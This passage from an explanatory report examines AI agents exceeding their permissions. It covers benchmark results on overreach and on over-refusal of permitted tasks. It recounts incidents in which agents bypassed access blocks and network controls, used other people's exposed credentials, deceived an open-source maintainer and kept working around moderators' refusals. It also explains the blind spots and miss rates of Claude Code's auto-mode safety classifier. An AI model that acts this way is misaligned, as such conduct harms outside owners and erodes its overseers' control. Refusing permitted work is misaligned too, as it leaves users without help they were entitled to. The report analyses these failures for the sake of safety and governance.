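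The way the researchers selected tasks also raises the rates. They ran each candidate task eight times with two trial models and normally kept it only if at least two runs involved a shortcut. Cao and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a stress test and say it doesn't estimate how common overreach is in ordinary use.

### The software around the model

A model can overreach far more often in one product than in another. Qu and colleagues put the same three models into four programming agents: Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. That gap of more than 26 points is larger than the gap between any two models in the same product, which was at most 15.9 points.

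The researchers attribute the gap to OpenHands' practice of asking whether to continue. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in Claude Code, OpenHands and Codex CLI, so the gap can't come from a person approving each command. It may come from the instructions built into each product or from how each one decides that a task is finished, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

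In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of product. Agents overreached in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands, 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 19.6% in Anthropic's, while the averages for the four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. The two studies used different models and different kinds of task, so both results may be right, but neither supports a general rule about which matters more.

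Software that reduces overreach can also make the agent less useful. Cao and colleagues tested a harness that makes an agent plan its steps before carrying them out. With one Qwen model, overreach fell from 61% of runs to 8%, but among the runs without overreach, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. With a Llama model, the smallest of the four tested, overreach rose and the completion share fell.

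### Refusing what the user permitted

An agent can also score well on tests of overreach by refusing too much. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested for both overreach and excessive refusal by varying separately whether an action looks risky and whether the agent may take it. A request to revoke an employee's access may be fully authorized even though it sounds alarming. A request to send out a monthly report sounds routine, but the recipient may have no right to see it.

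The researchers wrote 1,000 sets of four tasks. The tasks in each set share a topic and tools, and they cover ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. The agent often has to discover during the task what it is allowed to do, because the request alone doesn't make clear which resource the task will affect or what authorization applies.

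GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided unsafe actions in 99.9% of the forbidden tasks and completed 40.4% of the permitted ones. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without its safety training completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but avoided unsafe actions in only 66.4% of the forbidden ones.

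These results suggest that many agents respond more to how a request sounds than to whether anyone has authorized it. They don't show that a cautious agent must leave so many permitted tasks undone. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed 58.7% of the permitted ones, about twice as many as GPT-5.5. The researchers also trained a small extra model to revise an agent's reasoning just before it acts. Across ten setups, this raised the completion rate for permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 points, and the rate of avoiding unsafe actions by 5.4 points.

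GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of the permitted tasks, but it didn't necessarily refuse the rest, because an agent can also fail a task through incompetence. The researchers made the forbidden tasks by disguising harmful ones, and recognizing a disguised harmful task is a different skill from staying within the limits of an honest request. GPT-5.5's 99.5% result therefore doesn't mean that it would exceed its permissions in only 0.5% of ordinary tasks.

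### Why the rates can't be ranked

The same model's measured rate of overreach can vary widely between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of tasks in OpenHands, 27.7% in Claude Code, and 57.1% of the runs that offered a shortcut. The tasks, software and definitions of overreach differed between these tests.

| Test | What counts as overreach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AuthorizationBench | An action on the task's own list | 10.5–26.6% of runs |
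| Ji and colleagues | Acting on the wrong object or doing more than the job needs | 55.8–67.8% of runs, or of runs in which the agent acted |
| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorized change, or an unauthorized look at a listed sensitive place | 0.2–27.7% of runs |
| Cao and colleagues | A tool call listed as breaking professional norms or the system's rules | 2.9–60.5% of runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, OverAct | A tool call that the user's literal words don't require | 1.18–2.39 times the necessary calls |
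| Yang and colleagues | A forbidden change or a material risk, in harmful tasks that look routine | Avoided in 66.4–99.9% of runs |

An agent that does the same thing every time could score 0% on one test and 100% on another, because the tests count different things as excess. When the banking agent reads the user's card details after being asked for a balance, OverAct counts this as excess. AuthorizationBench would count it only if the task's contract listed it. Qu and colleagues would count it only if the details were in one of the sensitive places they had listed in advance. Ji and colleagues look mainly for changes to the system, so they would probably not count it.

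The researchers also disagree about how to judge actions the user never ruled out. Cao and colleagues count a risky action as overreach if a reasonable professional would have confirmed it first and the agent didn't ask, even if the user would have said yes. AuthorizationBench relies instead on a listed action and a simulated user who refuses it if the agent asks.

Automatic scoring adds errors. In a sample of 50 runs from the overeager-agents study, a program flagged 25 for overreach, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. All six false alarms came from one category, tasks where a file changes between an agent's check and its action. That category also had some of the highest overreach rates, so the study's totals are probably somewhat too high.

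Comparisons within a test are more reliable than overall rates. When researchers change one feature and keep the task, the agent and the scoring the same, a flawed definition of exceeding permissions affects both results. The effect of a vague request is therefore better established than any single overall rate.

### Whose property was at stake?

OverAct concerns the user's own data. The user may object if a banking agent fetches too much of it, but the agent hasn't entered anyone else's account. Several of the other tests involve people besides the user. The manager in the email task presumably never agreed to a search of their mailbox, and some tasks in AuthorizationBench have the agent send private information to a person with no right to it. But the researchers score these actions as breaches of the agent's permission and don't separately record what the other people allowed.

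Ji and colleagues' scoring program records who owns each object, and an agent fails if it acts on "a resource with a different owner". The same category includes acting on a protected resource or simply the wrong one, so the combined figure mixes harm to other people with mistakes among the user's own files.

The tasks closest to "cancel my job" are in the overeager-agents study, which includes 25 tasks about shared infrastructure and 24 about similar names. In a repeat of the main experiment, no agent overreached in the tasks about similar names. In the tasks about shared infrastructure, the overreach rate was 0% for Claude Code, 1.3% for Codex CLI, 2.0% for OpenHands and 10.4% for Gemini CLI.

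These low numbers are encouraging, but they don't show that agents would leave the colleague's job alone. Qu and colleagues attribute some categories with no recorded overreach to blind spots in their detector, which can miss changes an agent makes through a remote service, such as, potentially, a cluster's job queue. The running example is based on a case in Anthropic's own incident log, so the mistake does happen.

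Yang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of permission, because the tasks in each of their sets share a workflow. But they vary the action's consequences along with its authorization, and an action may be forbidden for reasons unrelated to who owns the object.

A test of ownership would keep the request, the job's name and the agent's tools the same, and change only whether the user or a colleague is named as the person who submitted the job. Another version would add a message from the colleague agreeing to the cancellation. If the agent canceled the job equally often in every version, it would be ignoring ownership. If it refused even when the colleague had agreed and the user had clearly asked to cancel that job, it would be reacting to the colleague's name rather than her consent.

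## What happened when agents acted on outsiders' systems?

In 2026, AI agents got into computer systems belonging to government agencies, companies and other outsiders without their consent. In the best-documented cases, the agents met a barrier while working on a task and went around it, and loosely worded instructions were seldom the main problem.

Most of these agents were being trained or tested by the companies that built them, so those companies were their principals. Many also ran without the safeguards that developers put on released products.

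The break-ins involved two failures. An agent told to attack a practice target can mistake a real company's system for it. An agent can also carry on after a system has refused it access. Clearer labels would help prevent the first failure, but they would do little to stop an agent that has been refused, because it already has reason to know it may not enter.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The website belongs to Services Australia, a government agency, and holds totals for the country's public health insurance, not individual patients' claims. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that one task behind the Australian incidents concerned government spending per person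 on medicines for skin conditions.

A task like that leaves open which sources the agent may use and what it should do if nobody has published the figure, but the agent had plenty of warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. Live Science reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent read unpublished files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

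If the agent had taken "research" in its ordinary sense, as reading what others have published and asking for the rest, it would not have broken in. It could still have tried the Medicare site after the Institute turned it away, because one office's refusal doesn't apply to another office's public pages. When those pages didn't have the figure, it should have reported that it couldn't find it. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had given it permission to break in.

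On September 25, OpenAI disclosed similar behavior on other websites, including those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education. The Indian Express reported that the agents were looking for authoritative public information and worked to bypass security measures to get it. The owner's wishes are easier to misjudge in these cases because the information was public. An agency that publishes a figure has agreed to let people read it, but it may still limit how software collects it, and it can use a security measure to communicate that limit.

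OpenAI also admitted that day that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users on other companies' websites. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but that agreement didn't cover publishing the images.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents therefore had permission to hack, but only inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and OpenAI's other systems.

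According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their tasks and went there to look for them. Because they had picked it out as a separate place, it is hard to believe the excuse that they took it for part of the hacking test.

The agents also met several signs that they should stop. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet, and the agent found a way past them. Agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, which their owners had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the company's live service, and they downloaded four code repositories marked as private, a clear sign of ownership.

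A hacking test has to leave the method open, so the wording of the task may not have ruled out these actions, but its purpose did. OpenAI wanted to measure whether the models could solve the problems, and copied answers would have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI's summary calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agent that interpreted its permissions according to the task's purpose would have left Hugging Face alone, but only because OpenAI happened not to want the answers.

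According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. He may be right, but the owner still has a complaint even if the agent acted in good faith, as was true with the cotton brokers.

#### The warnings in May and June

The behavior began before the hacking tests. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through one of OpenAI's internal services.

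Five days later another agent, in a run that did have internet access, couldn't find a file it needed. It came across a Hugging Face user's token and tried to use it to get the file. This is a real case of the found credential discussed earlier. The user had been careless with the token, but that didn't give the agent permission to use it.

OpenAI, the agents' principal, had evidence of overreach inside its own systems before any agent broke into Hugging Face's live service. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken over the internal service, and shut it down. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed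 to act on several such signs.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw the same problem when it measured the hacking skill of models from OpenAI and Anthropic in tests with live internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, agents took real-world actions that the researchers had not approved.

In the most serious cases, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project by inventing identities and manipulating a human maintainer into accepting its changes. Anyone may read such a project's code and suggest improvements, but a maintainer decides which ones go in. The agent sought approval from the person entitled to give it, but any approval it got would not have been consent, because it hid the facts that would have led the maintainer to refuse.

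The researchers had not explicitly asked for any of this. The agent would have stopped if it had read its permission to attack a test target as covering only that target, and not somebody else's project, however useful that project might be for reaching the target.

### Why the agents carried on

The Institute said that some of its tasks were misconfigured, which made the goal hard to reach in the intended way or impossible to reach at all. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time and computing power to work on it. The Medicare agent also ran out of permitted ways to get its figure.

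This resembles the tests in which a permitted path lay beside a forbidden shortcut, except that here the permitted path was sometimes missing. The pattern is suggestive but unproven, because agents that give up on impossible tasks don't produce incident reports. It still offers a usable way to read a grant of permission, which is that an agent unable to finish by any permitted means may only say so.

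Sometimes people refused the agents directly. OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on the pages of a German website called DseWiki. Wikis generally invite visitors to edit, so the first posts might have counted as permitted use, though hardly the use the site's owners had in mind. In June the site's moderators began deleting the pages, which ended any permission the agents had. One agent then posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find, according to an account of outside researchers' work in Fortune (2026).

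Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, told The Indian Express that developers should watch for "persistence past a refusal", not only for large spikes in activity. Such an alarm might have caught both the Medicare agent and the agents on the wiki. It would also go off whenever a researcher's agent finds one archive closed and properly tries another, so someone would still have to check whether the agent had moved to a different source or retried the one that blocked it.

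The problem had not gone away by the autumn. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not stay within scope well enough in the company's own tests.

### Real systems taken for practice targets

In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during web-connected cybersecurity tests. A review in September found a fourth incident, from January, according to Mint. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

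In this kind of test, the tester tells an agent to break into a practice system that the tester built and has agreed to have attacked. If the tester leaves an internet connection open by mistake, the agent can follow the instruction in good faith and still wrong a company that has never heard of the test. To notice the error, the agent would need to know who owns the system, which it can't learn by thinking about the word "attack". The Iowa courthouse testers were in a similar position because their written permission came from the wrong party.

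A real company's system usually contains clues that it is real, such as a company name or customers' records. But testers try to make practice targets realistic, so an agent may have learned to expect those clues in a simulation and can mistake a real system for a simulated one. An agent that noticed strong evidence of a real company and attacked anyway would have less of an excuse, and its failure would be more like the one at Hugging Face.

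Permission tied to a list of named targets would have stopped an honest mistake. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, later recommended this for every task, saying developers should define which systems and actions are in scope "and treat everything else as out of scope" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*). The rule suits a hacking test, where the list is short, but it is awkward for research. Nobody knows beforehand which websites will be useful, so the developer would have to permit a kind of source, such as pages open to any visitor.

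Anthropic announced on August 31 that it was adding explicit boundaries to its test environments, checking that sandboxes were properly sealed, and monitoring runs so that it could interrupt them. These steps put most of the burden on the tester. That seems right when an agent mistakes an outsider's system for its practice target, since the tester knows where the practice system ends and the agent may not.

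### A keyboard sold under "Always allow"

In September, Meta's AI agent, Muse, was handling the sale of a keyboard for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer. It accepted an offer of $600 and sent the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission. He had thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer.

The keyboard and the address were Robb's, so the agent didn't touch an outsider's property, and nobody had refused it anything. But the permission didn't specify which decisions "Always" covered. It could mean always sending messages to buyers or always closing a sale. Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, and promised to make the prompt clearer. A separate error had affected how the price was displayed.

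In Muse's defense, Robb had given a standing permission, and accepting offers is a large part of selling things. But a message can be corrected later, while accepting an offer may commit the seller, and an address can't be taken back. If Muse had read "Always" as covering only routine messages, it would have stopped to ask at $600. It is much less clear that Muse should have known to read it that way than that the Medicare agent should have known to stay out.

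Clearer wording can fix a case like this, because the person who gave the permission also owned everything at stake. Rewriting the prompt wouldn't have helped Services Australia, which had no part in the conversation.

### How the owners found out

OpenAI's security team, reviewing past runs, had recorded the Medicare break-in by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The company told Services Australia on September 10, about four weeks later and about twelve weeks after the break-in.

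The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said that OpenAI now watched its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Monitoring also worked faster in at least one other case. On September 20, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a restricted environment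 had contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Indian Express, an alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at the case three minutes later.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, contained it, reported it to the police, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI identified its own models as the likely source on July 20, informed Hugging Face, and disclosed this publicly the next day.

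On October 15, a CERT-In advisory described several cases in which AI models under research or evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organisations. Using credentials that the organisations had left exposed, the models read business records, including personal data and confidential material. Some agents found the same credential again and reused it in separate operations. CERT-In said the models had exceeded the authorization of their tasks. None of the affected organisations had noticed, and in every case the developer told the authorities after reviewing its own records.

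Reporting rules addressed to victims have little effect when the victims notice nothing. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* points out that Indian organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, but these organisations noticed nothing, so the six-hour period never began. CERT-In therefore asks developers to promptly tell both the agency and the affected organisation if an agent touches a real system. CERT-In did not name the developers or the organisations, so outsiders can't check whether the developers reported promptly in these cases.

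#### More than 100 notices

By September 26, OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations. It sends one when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its systems, and it says it also sends one when unsure. The categories of notice range from getting around access controls to "agent spam", meaning posts by agents on other people's websites. A notice doesn't imply that an agent saw private information or compromised a system.

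The criteria also concern security more than consent. Suppose a website's owner tells OpenAI to keep its agents away, and an agent then reads a few pages with no technical protection. The agent has ignored the owner's refusal, but on a strict reading OpenAI would have nothing to report, because the agent hasn't bypassed a control or slowed the site down.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to NPR, the state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. That figure counts incidents rather than organisations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or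 months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The agents on the German wiki were one such case.

In November, Australia's government accepted the recommendations of a review of the Medicare case and proposed a safety regulator. The planned law would require developers to disclose incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models, with significant penalties for failing to comply, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The government also ordered a stocktake of its own systems to find weaknesses that agents could exploit.

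### The missing count of uneventful runs

These cases show that agents can cross an outsider's barrier during an ordinary task, but not how often they do. Comparing the 100 notices with the billions of training and test runs in OpenAI's review is misleading, because many of those runs may never have come near anyone else's system, the review was unfinished, and one run can affect several organisations. A useful rate would need the number of runs in which an agent met an outsider's barrier and stopped, which the published reports don't give.

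The closest figure to a rate is the UK institute's 10 runs in 122, or about 8%. But these were hacking tests with live internet access, and some were set up wrongly, so 8% is not a good estimate of how often an agent would put malicious code in a stranger's project during an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

Much of the evidence also comes from the developers, who gave the agents their tasks, kept the records, and decided what to disclose. OpenAI may appear most often because its agents behaved worst or because it searched hardest for incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found nothing similar on Australian sites. That finding is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from Anthropic's review of its own records.

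OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents did at Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November the company agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, deeper access to its models and monitoring systems. These assessors can see far more than an ordinary outsider, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

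METR also keeps a database of incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. It held 44 by May 2026. The database can show what forms overreach takes, but it would exclude an agent that broke into a rival's system on its user's orders, because that agent did what its user wanted.

IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports a much higher figure from a survey of companies, 65% of which said one of their AI agents had acted outside its intended scope. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders whose organisations were using or considering such agents. Cequence Security, a security company with an interest in the problem looking large, commissioned the survey.

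The 65% is the share of companies that remember at least one such event, so a company with one harmless slip in thousands of runs counts as much as one with a serious breach every week. Of the companies that reported an event, 29.2% (roughly 38) said it had a measurable effect, such as exposed data or lost money. The figures don't separate a company's own property from anyone else's.

Respondents may also have misjudged their own agents' access. Although 48.5% were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% said they set agents up with the minimum access required.

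## Which presumptions can settle an unclear case?

An agent may read its instruction in context, look up what it easily can, and still not know whether a permission covers an action. A presumption then decides the case until better evidence turns up. Legislatures, courts, AI companies and researchers have supplied at least eight presumptions that could apply to AI agents. Seven narrow what an agent may do and one widens it, and each leads to a bad result in some cases.

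### Choices the agent makes itself

The strictest presumption is that anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic adopted it for auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. An agent's choice is not evidence of what the user chose. For example, a user who says "cancel my job" has asked for a job to be cancelled, but the agent has picked which one.

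The agent must therefore ask the user to confirm the job before deleting it. This applies even if the agent doesn't know who owns the job, so the colleague gets some protection even on a cluster that doesn't record who submitted each job.

Taken literally, though, the presumption forbids almost everything an agent does, since the agent also chooses its commands and their order. It would have to ask even if the user had only one job on the cluster. The presumption can also be too lenient. If the user gives the number of a colleague's job, the agent hasn't chosen the job, so it has no reason under the presumption to stop.

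### Details and new operations

A milder presumption is that the agent may fill in missing details from context but may not add operations. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses it to train a small model that checks what an agent is about to do on a phone. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find the address of his hotel and add it to tomorrow's calendar event. The agent may take the address from the booking confirmation, which is good evidence of where the hotel is. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward his itinerary to an outside email address, the agent may not follow it, because whoever wrote the confirmation has no authority over the user's email.

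On the cluster, cancelling is the operation and the job's number is the missing detail, so the agent may look for the number. An agent that picks the job with the closest name could claim to have done that. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by requiring supporting evidence for each detail, so a plausible value the agent happens to find isn't enough. The agent would need evidence such as a record that the user submitted the job, because a similar name only makes the job plausible.

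The presumption works badly when a detail matters more than the operation. Changing one digit of a job number adds no operation, but it can destroy a stranger's work. An agent can also pass off an extra operation as a detail, for instance by deleting a job's partial results and treating that as part of cancelling the job.

### Access and permission

One presumption is that technical access, such as a working password or a command the system accepts, isn't evidence of permission. People often set up more access than any one task needs so they don't have to change it later. The shared account's ability to delete every job on the cluster therefore doesn't settle whether an agent may delete any particular one.

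The presumption that access does not imply permission fails when owners give access as a way of giving consent. Someone who shares a document with a colleague and turns on editing has invited her to edit it, and an agent that ignored this would keep asking for permission she already has. The agent should check whether the owner set up the access for this user and for a similar purpose, neither of which is true of a token left in a configuration file.

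### Unknown owners

If the agent can't find out who owns a thing, it should presume that the thing is someone else's, because wrongly treating it as the user's can do more harm. A colleague whose job is mistaken for the user's may lose weeks of computation, while the reverse mistake only makes the user wait a little longer.

Suppose p is the probability that the job is the colleague's, L is what she would lose, and D is the cost to the user of a needless delay. Waiting has the lower expected cost when:

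p / (1 − p) > D / L

If losing the run would be a hundred times as bad as the delay, the agent should wait when there is at least about a 1% chance that the job is hers. This comparison applies only when ownership is in doubt. If the agent knows that the job is hers, it needs her consent, however small her loss would be.

Claude Code's auto mode has a similar default. According to Anthropic, it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online copies linked to that project. It treats everywhere else, including storage owned by the user's company, as external until someone lists it as trusted.

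Few files on a personal laptop carry an owner's name, and an agent that presumed all the unnamed ones belonged to other people couldn't tidy a folder. Their being on the user's laptop is evidence that the user owns them. The presumption also shouldn't override custom, such as the custom that anyone may read a public website without knowing who owns it.

### Refusals

When a system refuses an agent access, the agent should treat the refusal as a boundary. Most of the other presumptions concern what the user wanted, but a refusal usually reflects a decision by whoever controls the system. That is why Facebook's letter mattered in *Power Ventures*, and why the agent that kept trying the Medicare portal had little excuse.

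An agent can also evade a restriction without tampering with it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's rules now forbid its models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If the cluster blocks an agent from deleting a job, the agent must not ask another agent with wider access to delete it.

In the original case the cluster accepts the command, so this presumption doesn't protect the colleague. It is also too strict if the agent counts every error as a refusal, because a server may be busy, a password may have expired, or the agent may have mistyped a file's name. Retrying the same permitted route after a busy signal is harmless, but the presumption should stop the agent from looking for a different way in after "permission denied".

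### General words

General words in a grant of authority cover only the grant's main business, as the Kentucky court held in *Ping*, relying on section 37 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*. People who write sweeping phrases usually have a particular matter in mind and want to leave no gaps in it. An agent told to "do whatever it takes to cancel my job" may therefore search the queue and repeat a failed command, but may not give itself administrator rights.

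Zhang and colleagues apply a similar limit on phones. The instruction "Do what Ella tells you" doesn't by itself allow the agent to send Ella money, but an instruction to pay her up to a stated amount does.

The presumption helps little when the main business is very broad. A user who goes on holiday after telling an agent to "look after everything on the cluster" has set hardly any limit. The presumption can also prevent the agent from doing what the principal wanted. This is a serious problem with powers of attorney, because the person who signed one may later be too ill to widen it. An AI agent can usually message its user to ask for wider permission, so a narrow reading does the user less harm.

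### Powers that need express words

Some powers are dangerous enough that an agent should have them only if the principal named them. The clearest model is section 201(a) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law of 2006 that more than half of US states have adopted in some form. Under it, an agent needs an express grant to do any of the following:

- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime
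- make a gift
- create or change a right of survivorship, by which one co-owner takes the whole when the other dies
- create or change the naming of a beneficiary
- delegate the agent's authority to someone else
- give up the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, a pension that continues for the surviving spouse
- exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary, such as a trustee, and may delegate
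- refuse property that would otherwise come to the principal, an item that the model law leaves optional for each state.

Even a document that authorizes the agent to do everything the principal could do doesn't grant these powers. The Act's standard form has a separate line for the principal to initial beside each one, with a warning that using them could greatly reduce her property or change who gets it when she dies. A principal who signs a general grant may not have thought of such acts, and a dishonest agent could use them to enrich himself.

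OpenAI (2025) has a comparable list for AI models, which may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify themselves unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorize it. Delegation appears in both lists, probably because a principal who trusts one agent hasn't agreed to trust whomever that agent picks. A list for everyday tasks might add permanent deletion, publication, large purchases, and the use of credentials the user didn't supply for the task.

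A user who says "Cancel my job" has met the requirement to name a destructive act expressly, but he hasn't made clear which job he means. People can also use express words without realizing what they cover, as Robb did when he chose "Always" for his keyboard sale.

A user's express permission doesn't count as permission from an outside owner, either. Section 201(a) contains a version of this limit, under which even an express grant doesn't suffice if another agreement governing the property forbids the act.

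### Steps the task cannot do without

The permissive presumption is that permission for a task includes the steps the task requires. Agency law supports this in section 2.02, which covers "necessary or incidental" acts. A person who asks for a result normally accepts the unavoidable means of getting it, and permission that excluded those means would be useless. The agent may therefore look through the queue for the job's number.

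The agent that hit a login error may have needed another token to finish the task. But the user assumed the login would work when he gave the task, so he never considered whether the agent should use other people's tokens. The presumption should therefore cover only steps that are necessary in the situation the user had in mind. It also covers only steps that he has the right to permit, so it can't replace a colleague's consent.

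This presumption is separate from the rule that lets a sailor use a stranger's dock in an emergency, and from Wu's presumption about who may enter a website.

### How auto mode applies these rules

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, but people who see many such requests stop reading them. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block a proposed action. Anthropic lets the agent skip this check when it reads or searches files, since neither changes anything, and when it edits files in the project folder, since the user can review and undo those edits.

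The classifier receives shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, along with written instructions on how to judge them. It compares each action with more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user said. One rule blocks changes to shared resources or to jobs the agent didn't create. Others block searches for usable credentials and attempts to skip safety checks.

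The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue its way past the check by claiming, for example, that a target was definitely its own. It removed the results mainly because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

This causes a problem in the cluster case. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in the queue or made it up. It also can't access the owner's name listed beside the job, so it can't distinguish an agent that checked the owner from one that guessed.

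The check has two stages. A fast filter says only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
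| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks, but it also let through more than twice as much real overreach. The 17% is about nine of only 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

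In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's approval too broadly. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Presumptions about which acts are dangerous therefore seem easier to automate than presumptions about how much a person's words authorize.

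#### Who can lift a block

In later documentation, Anthropic explains which rules override others. Hard blocks apply whatever the user says. Soft blocks don't apply when a listed exception covers the action or the user's message directly and specifically describes it. For example, a user can authorize a force-push by writing "force-push this branch", but "clean up the repo" is too general.

The only built-in hard block is against sending data outside. A user could therefore lift a soft block protecting a colleague's job by naming the job and asking the agent to delete it. This design is sensible for working out what the user granted, but it doesn't check whether the colleague consented.

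Anthropic's classifier ignores permission rules in a project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who contributed to the project could authorize the agent on the user's behalf. An employee's personal exception can override a company's soft block, so a company that wants a limit its employees can't lift has to make it a hard block in its centrally managed settings or forbid the command before it reaches the classifier.

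The defaults have also changed over time. Anthropic's original rules blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, while later rules allow them unless something else about the push is dangerous.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

OpenAI added its two main rules for agents in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant who works for a client under an agreed scope of work. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI allows no exception to the agreed scope, even for an action that seems best for the user. An agent that can't finish within that scope must ask for a wider one. If the agent passes work to others, they must keep to the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

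The other rule is that, within that scope, the agent should choose steps that disturb users and outsiders as little as possible and are easy to reverse. Before taking a step it can't reverse, it should try to make a backup or do a trial run.

In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to show him the newsletters first and suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Checking the newsletters with him makes sense, because the assistant has to guess which ones he reads. Questioning the deletion is harder to defend, since he named the action and the emails. Anthropic's classifier would probably treat that part of his message as explicit enough.

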